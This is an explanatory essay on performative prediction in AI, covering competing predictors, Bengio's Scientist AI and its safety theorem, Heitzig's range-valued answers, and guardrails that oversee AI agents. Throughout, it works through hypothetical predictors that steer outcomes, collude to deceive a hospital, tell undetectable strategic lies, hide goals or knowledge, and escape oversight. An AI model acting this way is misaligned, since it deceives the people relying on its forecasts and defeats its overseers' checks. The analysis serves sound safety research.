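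Without competition, the predictors became the most accurate about the action the user chose, but their accuracy across all eight actions improved early on and then fell sharply. The user's benefit stopped rising when that decline began. Once a predictor's forecast for an action was badly wrong, it had an incentive to keep the user away from that action, and correcting the forecast would have made the user more likely to choose it. With competition, both kinds of accuracy and the user's benefit kept improving.

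Hudson set up the competition in two ways. In one, a model competed against an identical copy of itself. In the other, it made two slightly different predictions with different parts of its network switched off, a technique called dropout. This avoids training additional models, according to Manifund's *Avoiding Incentives for Performative Prediction in AI*. The two setups gave similar results.

A second experiment started with predictors that had already learned to steer. Competing against an identical copy reduced the steering about as well as training without any influence on the user. Competing with two different predictions reduced it faster and further. Hudson suspects this was because the user tried a wider range of actions. The findings held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, added more rivals or trained the models on historical data first.

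These results are encouraging, but they test the scoring arithmetic more than how predictors might act strategically. When a model competes with an identical copy, the difference between their scores is zero for every action, so the model can't gain by changing the user's choice. The experiments didn't include predictors that could plan, communicate or recognise one another.

### Collusion, shared errors and unequal knowledge

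Suppose the two hospital predictors could agree to deceive the hospital. Their payments always sum to zero, so they couldn't both profit from the agreement, and either could earn 0.09 by breaking it. A threat to retaliate later wouldn't keep either predictor from breaking it, because a predictor that reports the truth has an expected payment of at least zero, whatever its rival does.

However, the two predictors also lose nothing by colluding. If both understate drug A, each receives zero, just as if both were honest. Two copies of one model might reason, like the cooperating oracles Armstrong described, that whatever one does, the other will do too. Neither would then expect to gain by being honest alone, and even a slight preference for drug B could lead both to understate drug A. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scores for human experts who care which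 decision people take. To use that approach on an AI, a designer would need some idea of the AI's preferences.

Predictors can produce the same result by mistake. If both learned from the same faulty study, they might both wrongly predict that drug A cures 20% of patients. The hospital would use drug B, both predictors would be right about it, and nobody would discover the error about drug A. A joint score of zero can mean that both predictors are right or that both are equally wrong. To measure their accuracy, a user also needs their ordinary scores, which cover only the drugs that are used.

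Unequal knowledge is a more direct threat, because Hudson's theorem assumes that every predictor knows the real probabilities. Suppose two predictors both know that drug A cures 50%, but only one knows that drug B cures 25%, while the other believes it cures 45%. If the hospital averages the forecasts and both predictors report what they believe, it uses drug A and both receive zero. The better-informed predictor can do better by announcing 19% for drug A. The averages are then 34.5% for A and 35% for B, so the hospital uses drug B and never tests the lie about drug A. The informed predictor receives 0.04 because its rival's forecast for drug B is 20 points too high.

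In this case, using the more favourable forecast for each drug would protect the hospital, because the less-informed predictor still forecasts 50% for drug A. But it wouldn't prevent the exaggeration described earlier. If drug B really cures 40% of patients and one predictor honestly forecasts 5%, the other can gain by forecasting 51%. Its incentive is similar to that of the expert who wanted the manager to hire the developer she knew more about.

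Disagreement also gives predictors a stake in the outcome. If one predictor gives an event a 60% chance and the other gives it 40%, the first gains 0.2 if the event happens and loses 0.2 if it doesn't. This is harmless if neither has any further influence. But a predictor that could act on the world, or whose later answers affected the same event, would have a reason to bring about the outcome that favors it.

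Hudson names unequal information between the two predictors as the main open theoretical question, and considers it less worrying when both are part of the same model. The dropout experiments partly support this, because the model didn't become dishonest even though its two predictions differed. But two predictors inside one model are likely to share its mistakes. Training them separately on different data would make shared mistakes less likely, but it would also increase what each could gain from information the other lacks.

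## Can a predictor be trained to have no stake in its effects?

Hidden answers, separate forecasts for each action and competing predictors all remove something a predictor could gain by steering events. Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators would rather train a predictor that never had anything to gain. People could then read all of its answers, except any that a safety check held back.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the Scientist AI as a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. To avoid self-fulfilling answers, the inference machine could make predictions about an imagined world in which it didn't exist or had no effect. Like a counterfactual oracle's answers, those predictions can become false once people read them. In the 2026 version, the Predictor, which estimates probabilities, also forecasts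 the effects of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues rely on its training to stop it from choosing answers for the sake of those effects.

### Recording who said what

An ordinary language model learns to continue text that people wrote, so it learns what people would say, even when they are mistaken or lying. Good calibration doesn't solve this, because a model could predict exactly how often people write "AI will never surpass humans" (an example from the 2025 paper) without estimating whether the sentence is true.

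The Scientist AI's training data would contain two kinds of record. A communication act records that a source said something, and when and where. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that calls its product safe. The data would record only that the company made this claim on a certain date, and the Predictor has to infer from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

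Whenever a source makes a claim, the design requires the Predictor to consider that the source may have made it because it is true. Suppose half of similar products are safe, and companies claim safety for 95% of safe products and 80% of unsafe ones. A company's claim then raises the chance that its product is safe from 50% to only 54%. If an independent laboratory also calls the product safe, and such laboratories do so for 90% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones, the chance rises to 84%.

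This is Bayesian reasoning. The Predictor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible causal account of the world and favours the simpler ones. It then updates these probabilities on the data. The result is the posterior,

P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n),

where P_0 is the prior and D_n is a fixed dataset of n records. For Bengio and colleagues, an honest Predictor is one that reports the posterior as closely as it can, whatever the answer might bring about. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are misleading or too few. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a dataset this large, so a neural network approximates it. A second model, the Explainer, suggests statements that might help to answer a question, and the Predictor estimates how likely each of them is to be true.

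Nobody has yet built the step that labels the data, and the 2026 paper lists requirements for it but doesn't give a finished method. Some data will be hard to label. For example, a temperature in a spreadsheet could be a direct measurement or just a claim by whoever typed it in. If the labelling step recorded a false claim as a fact, the Predictor would treat it as certain. The design reduces this risk by treating most sources as claims, but that leaves the Predictor with few confirmed facts outside science and mathematics to learn from.

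### Forecasting an effect without gaining from it

In the town that might run out of petrol, the chance of a shortage is 20% plus half of the announced probability. A predictor that maximised its expected Brier score would announce 0%.

The Scientist AI's Predictor would instead answer questions in which the announcement is already fixed.

| Question | Honest answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is a shortage, given do(announce 0%)? | 20% |
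| How likely is a shortage, given do(announce 40%)? | 40% |
| How likely is a shortage, given do(announce 100%)? | 70% |

If the developers used the Brier score, answering r to the first question would give an expected loss of (r − 0.2)² + 0.16. The score-maximising predictor gained by shrinking the second term. Here the question fixes the announcement, so the second term is 0.16 whatever the Predictor answers, and it does best by answering 20%. The Predictor can therefore learn that announcing 0% calms drivers, but it gains nothing from calming them.

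Separate code, called the scaffold, decides what to publish. It searches for a self-consistent announcement, which in this town is 40%. If there are several, it picks one using written rules that people can inspect. It can also withhold an answer if the Predictor assigns too high a probability to that answer causing harm. Training never adjusts the Predictor based on what would have happened if the scaffold had published something else.

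The Predictor can answer the questions in the table only if its data show how drivers react to forecasts, and the town's old records contain none. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small situations in which a prediction affects the outcome, and adding the results to the dataset. This partly answers an objection to the 2025 proposal. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system can't work out what causes what unless it acts on the world or makes causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally come before their effects.

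The 2026 design makes the stronger assumption that any mechanism that produces a future event also produced some past event. This is plausible for drivers who have heard shortage warnings on the radio, but less plausible for people's reaction to the first AI they trust more than any human expert.

### What developers may do with the results

Consequence-invariant training never uses the effects of releasing a prediction to change or select the predictor. This rule applies to the quantity that training minimises, the way training adjusts the network, and the choice among versions saved during training.

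Suppose petrol runs out in 30% of the months for which the developers publish a forecast of 20%. They can add each month's forecast and outcome to the dataset for a later predictor, which would learn from them how drivers react. But they must not test two saved versions in different towns and keep the one with the lower error, because that would favour a version that steers the outcome by announcing 0%.

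The rule applies even to effects everybody wants, so developers may not reward a forecast for preventing a shortage. It also rules out the usual way of training chatbots, which is to reward answers that people approve of, because approval is an effect of the answer. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio set up to develop the design, attributes flattery and unintended goals to this kind of training.

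Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. They consider ways of swapping future outcomes that leave the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, and require training to work the same way after such a swap. They illustrate this with a counter that moves one step left or right each turn. The chance of a step to the right equals whatever the predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%, so every announcement in this range is true. A predictor could steer the counter toward +10 by announcing 75% whenever the counter was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above, and an auditor who checked its accuracy would find nothing wrong.

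Left and right are mirror images in this example. A predictor that treats them alike and announces 75% at −5 must announce 25% at +5. The predictor aiming for +10 announces 75% in both places, so it violates the symmetry. But a predictor that always pushed the counter back towards zero would satisfy it, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and add that the protection depends on the number of such symmetries, which they don't analyse.

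Outside such examples, symmetries are harder to find. Swapping a bank's collapse with its survival would also mean swapping everything that follows from each, and the two futures would still have to be equally likely. The symmetry requirement also covers only the training process, so the finished predictor could violate it by making uneven mistakes. Bengio and colleagues concede that outsiders would find the requirement difficult to test from a system's answers.

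### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

A training method that doesn't reward steering could still produce a dangerous predictor, because the result depends partly on chance, such as the network's random starting values. The main theorem of the 2026 paper gives an upper bound on the probability of this.

The designers first name a harmful event, such as the AI escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, after the safety check, would raise the odds of that event by more than a chosen limit compared with releasing nothing. Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible predictors into loss bands, which are groups with about the same training loss. The theorem states that

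chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the network's weights are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in a band. For example, if no band starts with more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

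In the proof, each band's dangerous share is at most R_shell at the start of training and never exceeds C_bad times that starting share. The overall chance is an average of the bands' shares, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The proof doesn't show that either factor is small, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice. Random networks almost never predict well, so researchers can't generate many accurate ones and count how many are dangerous.

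Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small by imagining a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Seriously harming 100 users might require the predictor to misjudge 100 replies for each of them. If 1% of predictors in a loss band would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They describe this figure as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence the share could be far larger. For example, if one predictor in a million had a single fault that made it misjudge all these replies, R_shell would be at least about one in a million. The argument also doesn't cover harm that a single large mistake could cause.

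The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence-invariant training, which does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour some other feature that dangerous predictors happen to share. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing predictors with similar losses to see whether anything that influences training, such as the size of the corrections, distinguishes the dangerous ones. Researchers could also search a loss band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

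The theorem also defines danger in terms of the posterior, meaning what the data suggest would happen. A predictor can therefore count as safe even if it causes harm through a hazard that the data give no hint of. Even a perfect predictor might fail, because many answers that each pass the safety check could add up to a serious risk. The argument depends on the assumption that this doesn't happen. If that assumption holds, a predictor that closely matches the posterior will be safe, and enough computing power should produce one. The theorem is needed for the imperfect predictors that training produces along the way.

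The guarantee covers one predictor at a time. Suppose ten companies each release a predictor that raises the odds of a disaster by 10%, within the limit they have chosen. If the effects multiply, together they raise the odds to about 2.6 times what they were. Bengio and colleagues leave interacting predictors to future work.

### When one predictor's results train the next

Each predictor learns from a fixed dataset, but its answers may affect the data used to train the next one. Whether this feedback leads predictors to steer outcomes depends on how developers use that data.

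In the petrol town, ordinary retraining moves the forecast from 20% to 30% and then to 35%, on its way to 40%. A third Scientist AI predictor could reach 40% sooner by comparing the results of the first two forecasts. Raising the announced forecast by 10 points raised the real chance by 5, so if the predictor assumes a straight-line reaction, the scaffold can calculate that a forecast of 40% will stay true. Both methods lead to the self-consistent answer because neither rewards a predictor for making the town easier to predict.

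The predictors still influence what their successors can learn. If the first few forecasts of a bank run are close to 90%, the records will show how depositors react to such forecasts but contain little evidence about how they would react to 10%. Later predictors might then miss the 10% answer, even though nobody rewarded the earlier ones for causing runs.

Steering could come back if people chose predictors by their results in use. Suppose one company's predictor announces 40% in its towns and a rival's announces 0%. The rival's expected Brier loss is lower by 0.04, so a buyer who compared only the scores would prefer it. If each company served one town, the buyer would need about 35 years of monthly forecasts before the difference was twice its standard error. With 50 towns each, it would take about nine months.

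Bengio and colleagues forbid developers from using a deployment's results to select future predictors. But they can't stop customers from doing so, and their theorem covers only a single training run. Customers could avoid rewarding predictors that steer outcomes by using Boeken and colleagues' score for repeated outcomes.

A predictor that had acquired a goal might also try to influence the data its successors learn from. The paper's reply is that the predictor's own training wouldn't reward this, because its dataset is already fixed. That is a good reason not to expect training to teach such behaviour, but a predictor could still acquire the goal by accident.

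### Goals that nobody rewarded

The discussion of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* includes an argument that predictors may be likely to develop goals by accident. A consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses its outputs for their effects, can handle a wider range of problems than a set of rules of thumb can, so the model that best predicts the data may be one. A commenter objected that this describes an agent trapped in a box and told to make predictions, whereas developers normally build a predictor by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating.

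In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that predictors with goals are an exponentially small fraction of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. Bengio and colleagues add that a predictor with the lowest possible loss would match the posterior exactly. A predictor with a hidden goal would have a higher loss, because some of its answers would have to differ from the posterior.

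However, a predictor's lies might not raise its training loss by much. Suppose questions about safety carry 1% of the weight in training, and the predictor reports a 1% risk instead of 91% on one in every thousand of them. If the loss were the average squared gap between its answers and the posterior, these lies would add only about 0.000008. Training might never remove such a small error, so the safety argument depends mainly on dangerous predictors being rare among those with similar losses. A single hidden goal could also cause thousands of mistakes, so multiplying the probabilities of those mistakes as if they were independent may make such predictors seem much rarer than they are.

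*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that goals could also come from human writing, which developers would struggle to do without, because a model trained on it can play a malicious character. The 2026 design addresses this by recording human writing as claims to explain and by not starting from an existing language model. The Predictor must still learn how dishonest people behave to forecast their actions. Bengio and colleagues argue that it can model such people without adopting their goals, as a historian can describe a fraud without committing one.

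A system with no goals could still give dangerous advice, according to the same critique. If asked how to cure cancer, it might describe steps that include building an AI agent to do the work. The Predictor in the 2026 design only estimates the probability that a statement is true, so the plan would have to come from a person or from other software. The safety theorem doesn't cover people who misuse the Predictor or agents that developers build around it.

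### Knowledge that the predictor doesn't report

A predictor's network might also contain information that never appears in its answers. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the problem of getting a system to report this information, and not just what a person would say, as eliciting latent knowledge. A guardrail would be no use if it detected a dangerous plan but reported only that most experts would approve of the plan.

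The Scientist AI is meant to make this knowledge available by letting users ask how likely x is to be true and, separately, how likely a certain person is to say x. The Explainer lists the statements behind an answer, and the Predictor gives a probability for each. If the Predictor gave high probabilities both to a plan being harmless and to statements that implied harm, the contradiction would raise its training loss, and an auditor could notice it. Bengio claims such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie.

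This claim depends on the Predictor understanding "x is true" in the way its designers intend. It might instead learn that the phrase means "experts would agree that x". If the experts were right about every fact the developers could check, both meanings would fit those facts equally well. They would give different answers only where experts are wrong, which is where an independent predictor would be most useful. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn the intended meaning because a single fact can explain many people's statements, along with measurements and their consequences, but they treat this as an assumption for researchers to test.

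They also admit that they have only partly solved the problem of latent knowledge. The network may contain information that it can't express in words, and the Explainer can't list statements that nobody can write down. They argue that their safety theorem doesn't need a full solution, because hidden knowledge is dangerous only if it leads to a pattern of wrong answers, and the theorem already limits the chance of such patterns. But that limit is useful only if C_bad × R_shell is small.

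Researchers could first test these assumptions with a small prototype. Bengio and colleagues propose checking whether the Predictor gives consistent answers when a question is rephrased or translated, and whether it distinguishes a claim being true from someone making it. They also suggest retraining an existing language model on labelled data to see whether its answers become more honest, although the full design would start from scratch. Their paper reports no experiments. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper in July, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". In September, Lu and Bengio still described the Scientist AI as a set of design requirements.

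## What should be reported when several answers would each come true?

A founder asks an oracle whether her startup will succeed. A high figure encourages her and a low one discourages her, so the answer changes her chances. Heitzig gives this example a made-up reaction curve,

f(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9),

and assumes that she would have a 40% chance if the oracle gave no answer.

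| What the founder hears | Her real chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% |

Answers of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true, so they can't be ranked by accuracy, and whoever picks the answer also picks her chance of success. Staying silent also sets her chance, at 40%. If she were told 40%, the answer would be false, because hearing it would lower her chance to 31%.

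### Letting the predictor or a written rule decide

If the predictor picks, its choice may have nothing to do with the founder's interests. As with the bank, the true answers of 10% and 90% tie for the best expected Brier score, so a predictor that chose between them by score would have no reason to prefer her probable success to her probable failure. A predictor that kept correcting its own draft would end at 10% if it started below 80%, and at 90% if it started above. A predictor that had acquired a goal could choose whichever answer served that goal. With 20 such questions, each with two true answers, it could choose among more than a million combinations without giving a false answer.

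To choose the answer that is better for people, the predictor would have to know what is good for them. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that oracles were supposed to avoid that problem. It also describes a predictor that reports what would happen if a much simpler oracle had answered in its place, which always gives a single figure. If the simple oracle always said 50%, the predictor would tell the founder 42%, and her real chance would then be 33%. If the simple oracle always said 85%, the predictor would tell her about 85%, which would be nearly true. The choice of simple oracle therefore has a large effect on what happens to her.

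Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold, which must follow written criteria. These may include how closely an answer matches its own predicted effect, how well calibrated the Predictor is on fixed data, and how likely an answer is to lead to a harm the designers have named. The founder's three answers all match their effects exactly and come from the same Predictor, so only the predicted harm could distinguish them.

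This rule works well in the earlier bank example, because almost everyone prefers a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance. It is less clear what counts as harm to the founder. Suppose a founder who hears 10% keeps her job and risks nothing, while one who hears 90% puts in her life savings and loses them one time in ten. The rule picks 90% if the harm is that her startup fails, but 10% if the harm is losing her savings.

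Bengio and colleagues call the choice of harmful event a very difficult normative question and leave it open. They argue that the definition needn't be perfect, because it affects only the safety check and their analysis of it. But once the scaffold also uses the definition to break ties, it determines which true answer people receive. If the chosen harm is a catastrophe, such as an AI escaping human oversight, the founder's three answers would carry almost the same risk, and tiny errors in the estimates could determine what happens to her.

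People may also react differently once they know the rule. If depositors know that a newspaper always publishes the calmest forecast that could come true, they may find 10% less reassuring. The Predictor would have to estimate how they react to a figure chosen that way, and 10% might no longer be self-consistent.

### Handing over the choice or the whole curve

The oracle could instead list all three answers and let the founder pick. She would presumably pick 90%. But hearing 90% raised her chances when she took it as news about her company, and a figure she picks herself isn't news about her company. She would also know that 10% would have come true if the oracle had reported only that. In Heitzig's example, a founder who is given several figures reacts to the lowest and the highest, so a list from 10% to 90% would leave her with a 41% chance, which isn't on the list.

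The founder's choice of forecast might still work if it influenced other people. If investors saw only a published forecast of 90% and trusted it, their money could make it come true. The founder would then be deciding what investors believe. In the case of a bank, the managers would want to publish a 10% chance of failure, while a speculator who had bet against the bank would want 90%. Letting "the user" choose therefore means first deciding whose choice counts.

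The oracle could publish the whole reaction curve instead of picking one figure, but the founder would then react to the curve. Each point on it gives her chance if she hears one figure and nothing else, so no point describes her chance once she has read the whole curve. The oracle could add a forecast for that case, but she would react to that forecast too, and several versions of it might come true.

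The curve could still be useful to her because, unlike a single figure, it would show that her chances depend heavily on her own confidence. But she would have to trust it, because she never hears one figure by itself and so never tests any point on the curve. If the startup fails, she may not be able to tell whether the oracle drew the curve correctly.

A regulator could receive the bank's curve in private and then decide what to announce. Depositors would not react to a curve they hadn't seen, so it would still describe how they would respond to each possible announcement. The regulator would also have to choose between 10% and 90%, which may be acceptable if the public can hold the regulator to account.

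### Reporting every outcome that could follow

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, built by a rule that leaves it nothing to choose. The set has to allow for readers who take in only part of it. A founder who reads "31% or 40%" might believe both figures are possible, fix on one of them, or ignore the answer altogether. The rule works as follows:

1. Start with the chance if the oracle gives no answer.
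2. Work out what would happen if the reader adopted any part of the answer so far, including none of it.
3. Add every outcome that isn't already in the answer.
4. Repeat until nothing new appears.

To apply this rule, the oracle has to know how the founder reacts to sets as well as to single figures. Heitzig assumes that uncertainty pulls her towards the 40% chance she would have had without an answer. If m is the midpoint between the lowest and highest figures she believes and w is the distance between them, her chance is

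(1 − 0.6w) × f(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

For the range from 10% to 90%, m is 0.5, f(m) is about 0.417 and w is 0.8. Her chance is therefore 0.52 × 0.417 + 0.48 × 0.4, or about 41%.

The answer starts with the figure 40%. A founder who hears 40% has a 31% chance, so the rule adds 31%. If she then believes only 31%, her chance is 23%, and if she believes both figures, it is 27%, so the answer becomes 23%, 27%, 31% and 40%. She can believe any combination of these four figures, including none, which gives 16 readings, and the rule works out the outcome of each in the next round. Eventually the answer fills the range from 10% to about 26%, with scattered separate figures above it up to 40%. It contains 10% but neither 80% nor 90%, because no reading of the figures in any round leads to an outcome above 40%.

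The finished set is self-consistent because, whichever part of it the founder adopts, her real chance is one of the figures in the set. The rule includes a figure only if it is the outcome of some way of reading the answer, or a limit that such outcomes approach.

The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set of this kind always exists. It applies to any rule that turns sets into sets, as long as adding members to the input never removes any from the output. Such a rule leaves some sets unchanged, and one of these is contained in all the others. Heitzig's rule meets the condition because adding to an answer never rules out a reaction that the shorter answer allowed.

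The theorem holds even if people don't react smoothly. In the epidemic example, where no single number could be right, Heitzig's rule starts the answer at 100%, because without a forecast the policy makers do nothing. If they hear 100%, they impose distancing, so the rule adds 0%. If they hear 0%, they do nothing, and the outcome is 100% again. If they hear both figures and choose either policy, the outcome is already in the answer, so the rule adds no more figures. "Either 0% or 100%" is true, but it doesn't help them decide, whereas separate forecasts with and without distancing would.

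### The even-handed version

Leaving out 80% and 90% might seem unfair to the founder, since both would come true if she heard them. Heitzig's alternative version of the rule starts with the 40% baseline and all the self-consistent figures, then adds outcomes in the same way. In this example, it gives the whole range from 10% to 90%.

Heitzig calls picking a version a real modelling choice between saying as little as possible and treating all the self-consistent answers alike. The choice also affects the founder's chance of success. Under his formula, it is 40% if she gets no answer, 22% after she reads the smallest set, and 41% after she reads the even-handed range.

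The even-handed range has so little effect partly because Heitzig built the pull towards 40% into the example. But a range from 10% to 90% also seems of little use to the founder, who presumably knew already that she might well succeed or fail.

In both versions, a single rule fixed in advance determines which answer the predictor gives to every question. The predictor therefore can't favour one founder over another by switching rules. People still have to choose the rule, and their choice still influences what happens.

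### When the answer is a simple range

The smallest set in the startup example has gaps, which would be awkward to report. It is also hard to compute, because the number of ways to read an answer doubles with every figure added, reaching 65,536 for an answer with 16 figures.

Heitzig therefore suggests allowing only unbroken ranges. If the reaction curve is continuous and never slopes downwards, and if hearing a range never leads to an outcome that none of its individual figures would lead to, the answer runs from the chance with no forecast to the self-consistent answer reached by starting there and repeatedly correcting the forecast.

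For the town that might run out of petrol, the oracle would report "20% to 40%". For the bank, if the chance of a run without a forecast is 5%, it would report "5% to 10%", which is narrow enough to be useful and leaves out the alarming 90%. Heitzig also shows that if nobody's reaction affects the event, the range shrinks to the ordinary single forecast.

With whole percentages, the computation finishes within about a hundred rounds, because each round either widens the range by at least one percentage point or is the last. The oracle rounds the ends outwards, so its range is never narrower than the exact method would give. The method also works for events with more than two outcomes, but the range becomes a many-sided region that takes much more computation to find.

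Reporting the range loses some precision even when only one answer is self-consistent. In the petrol example that answer is 40%, and the oracle could simply report it. Once drivers have heard any figure between 20% and 40%, the real chance is between 30% and 40%. The range includes figures below 30% only because the rule allows for drivers who ignore the forecast.

The loss is greater for self-defeating forecasts. For the traffic jam on the bridge, a forecast of 50% would be exactly right. But if drivers react to a range as they would to some figure within it, Heitzig's rule gives "32% to 80%" instead.

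### What the range depends on

The chance of the outcome if the oracle gives no answer determines which self-consistent answer the oracle finds. Suppose the founder reacts to a range as she would to its midpoint. This assumption satisfies Heitzig's conditions for a simple range.

| Chance with no answer | Range reported | Her chance after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% to 40% | 18% |
| 79% | 10% to 79% | 35% |
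| 81% | 81% to 90% | 86% |

Mistakenly estimating the baseline at 79% instead of 81% would lower her real chance by 51 points. Estimating a baseline near 80% with a standard error of one point would require results from about 1,600 similar startups whose founders had received no answer. A popular oracle would have few such cases unless it sometimes withheld its answers, as a counterfactual oracle does.

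Heitzig explains why reporting the range from the baseline to the nearest stable answer fails. If the baseline is 60%, the nearest stable answer is 90%, so the oracle would report "60% to 90%". But a founder who focused on the 60% would have a 54% chance, which is outside the range. Corrections from 60% lead down to 10%, even though 90% is closer.

The rule also needs estimates of how people would react to answers they have never received. There are 5,151 possible ranges with ends at whole percentages, and each real question shows the reaction to only one of them. There are fewer reactions to estimate if we assume that people react to a range as they would to a figure inside it, but they might find a wide range more alarming than any single figure in it. Heitzig lists estimating these unseen reactions as an open problem.

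A predictor that can't choose among the finished answers can still influence events, because its estimates determine those answers. If it had the goal of making the founder fail, it could report her baseline as 79% when it was 81%. The resulting range of 10% to 79% would contain her real chance of 35%, so the outcome wouldn't reveal the false estimate. Heitzig proposes training the predictor only on the accuracy of its estimates, never on which answer the search then selects. As in the Scientist AI design, this removes the reward for steering events, but the predictor could still acquire a goal by accident.

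Heitzig suggests that his rule could replace the harm-based tie-break in that design, because it needs no definition of harm. But the scaffold there publishes one figure, so its developers would have to change it to publish ranges. They would also be relying on one 2026 preprint, which supports the proposal with proofs and invented reactions rather than trials with people. A useful trial would randomly assign founders or depositors to hear a single figure, a range or nothing, and check whether the outcomes fell inside the rule's ranges.

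## What goes wrong when predictions are used to oversee an AI system?

An AI agent that runs a company's computers might delete a database or install a faulty update. To oversee it, the company could use a predictor to estimate whether each proposed action would cause harm, or whether a human supervisor would approve it. The company could also ask the agent what it would do in a given situation. Like forecasts of bank runs, these predictions affect what happens. They also affect what evidence the company collects, and therefore whether anyone can discover that a prediction was wrong.

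### Blocking an action because of its predicted harm

The guardrail in the Scientist AI design estimates how much an action would raise the chance of a named harm, compared with holding back, and blocks the action if the increase reaches a threshold. Harm that would have happened anyway therefore doesn't count against the action. Bengio and colleagues measure the increase in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, and a log-odds threshold limits how many times larger the odds may become. Raising the chance of harm from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, while raising it from 10% to 11% increases them by only about a tenth. A guardrail that allows the odds to grow by up to half would block the first increase but permit the second, although each means one extra harm per 100 actions.

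The comparison also assumes that holding back is safe. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair a vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. The system then installs the patch, asks for more checks or human approval, or withholds it. But withholding the patch leaves the vulnerability open. If the designers have counted only service interruptions as harm, the guardrail could block a patch that would have prevented a much more likely attack. Bengio and colleagues accept that the threshold needs separate analysis when holding back is risky, and that the agent then needs some cautious default action.

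### A record with no harm in it

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions. Of these, 900 are routine and harmless. The other 100 are changes to a live database, and 50 of them would do harm. The guardrail correctly estimates a 50% risk for database changes and blocks all 100.

| Type of action | Proposed | Released | Harm on record | Harm if all were released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
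| Database change | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

If the developers now retrain the predictor on the question "Did harm follow the proposal?", it will predict that database changes are safe. The guardrail will release the next 100, and 50 of them will do harm. If the developers always retrain on the newest records, the guardrail will alternate between blocking all database changes and releasing them all, like the policy makers whose response to an outbreak forecast changed once the forecast crossed 50%.

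Keeping all the old records slows this cycle but doesn't end it. Suppose the guardrail blocks a type of action if its estimated risk is at least 10%. After it releases one batch of 100 database changes, the recorded harm rate jumps to 25%. Each blocked batch then adds 100 proposals and no harm to the records, which lowers the rate until it falls below 10% and the guardrail releases another batch. In the long run, it releases one batch in five, causing an average of 10 harms per 1,000 proposals. The recorded rate hovers around whatever threshold the developers set.

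The developers asked whether harm would follow a proposal, but that depends on the guardrail as well as the action. They should have asked whether harm would follow if the system released the action, and the record contains no such outcomes for database changes. Noting which actions the guardrail blocked would stop the predictor from learning that those actions are safe, but it wouldn't supply the missing outcomes.

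Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have failed to appear in court, one of the things a risk score is meant to predict. The missing outcomes also hide false alarms. Once the guardrail blocks them, the 50 harmless database changes look the same as the 50 harmful ones, so a predictor that exaggerated their danger would go uncorrected, like the forecaster who lied about a drug that the hospital never used.

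Training only on the released actions can fail too. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, with an example that can be retold in terms of loans. Every applicant would repay. One in ten belongs to group A and the rest to group B. The lender's crude model can raise its forecast of repayment for A above 50% only by lowering its forecast for B by the same amount, and it can't favour B. If the model were trained on everyone's records, its best forecast would be 50% for both groups. But if the model starts out slightly favouring A, the lender accepts only A, sees that all of them repay, and retrains the model to favour A as much as it can. The forecasts might end up at 95% for A and 5% for B. The model is then badly wrong about nine applicants in ten, although its forecasts haven't changed anybody's behaviour.

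A more flexible model could rate each group separately, but it would still have no evidence about B.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to release a few risky actions at random. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes a gate that decides which actions an AI carries out and so censors its own training data. Because the gate sets the chance of releasing each action, developers can divide each observed outcome by that chance, as Chen and colleagues do when they score forecasts. If the gate releases 10 of the 100 database changes at random and 5 do harm, each harm counts ten times, which gives the right estimate of 50. But this method allows five real harms, and would be unacceptable for actions that might be catastrophic.

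Developers could instead try the blocked actions in a simulation, such as a copy of the database. Suppose 40 of the 50 harmful changes also fail there, while the other 10 fail only when real customers are using the system. A predictor trained on these results would estimate a 40% risk, which is close enough to keep the guardrail working. But if those 10 changes have something in common, the predictor may learn that changes of that kind are safe.

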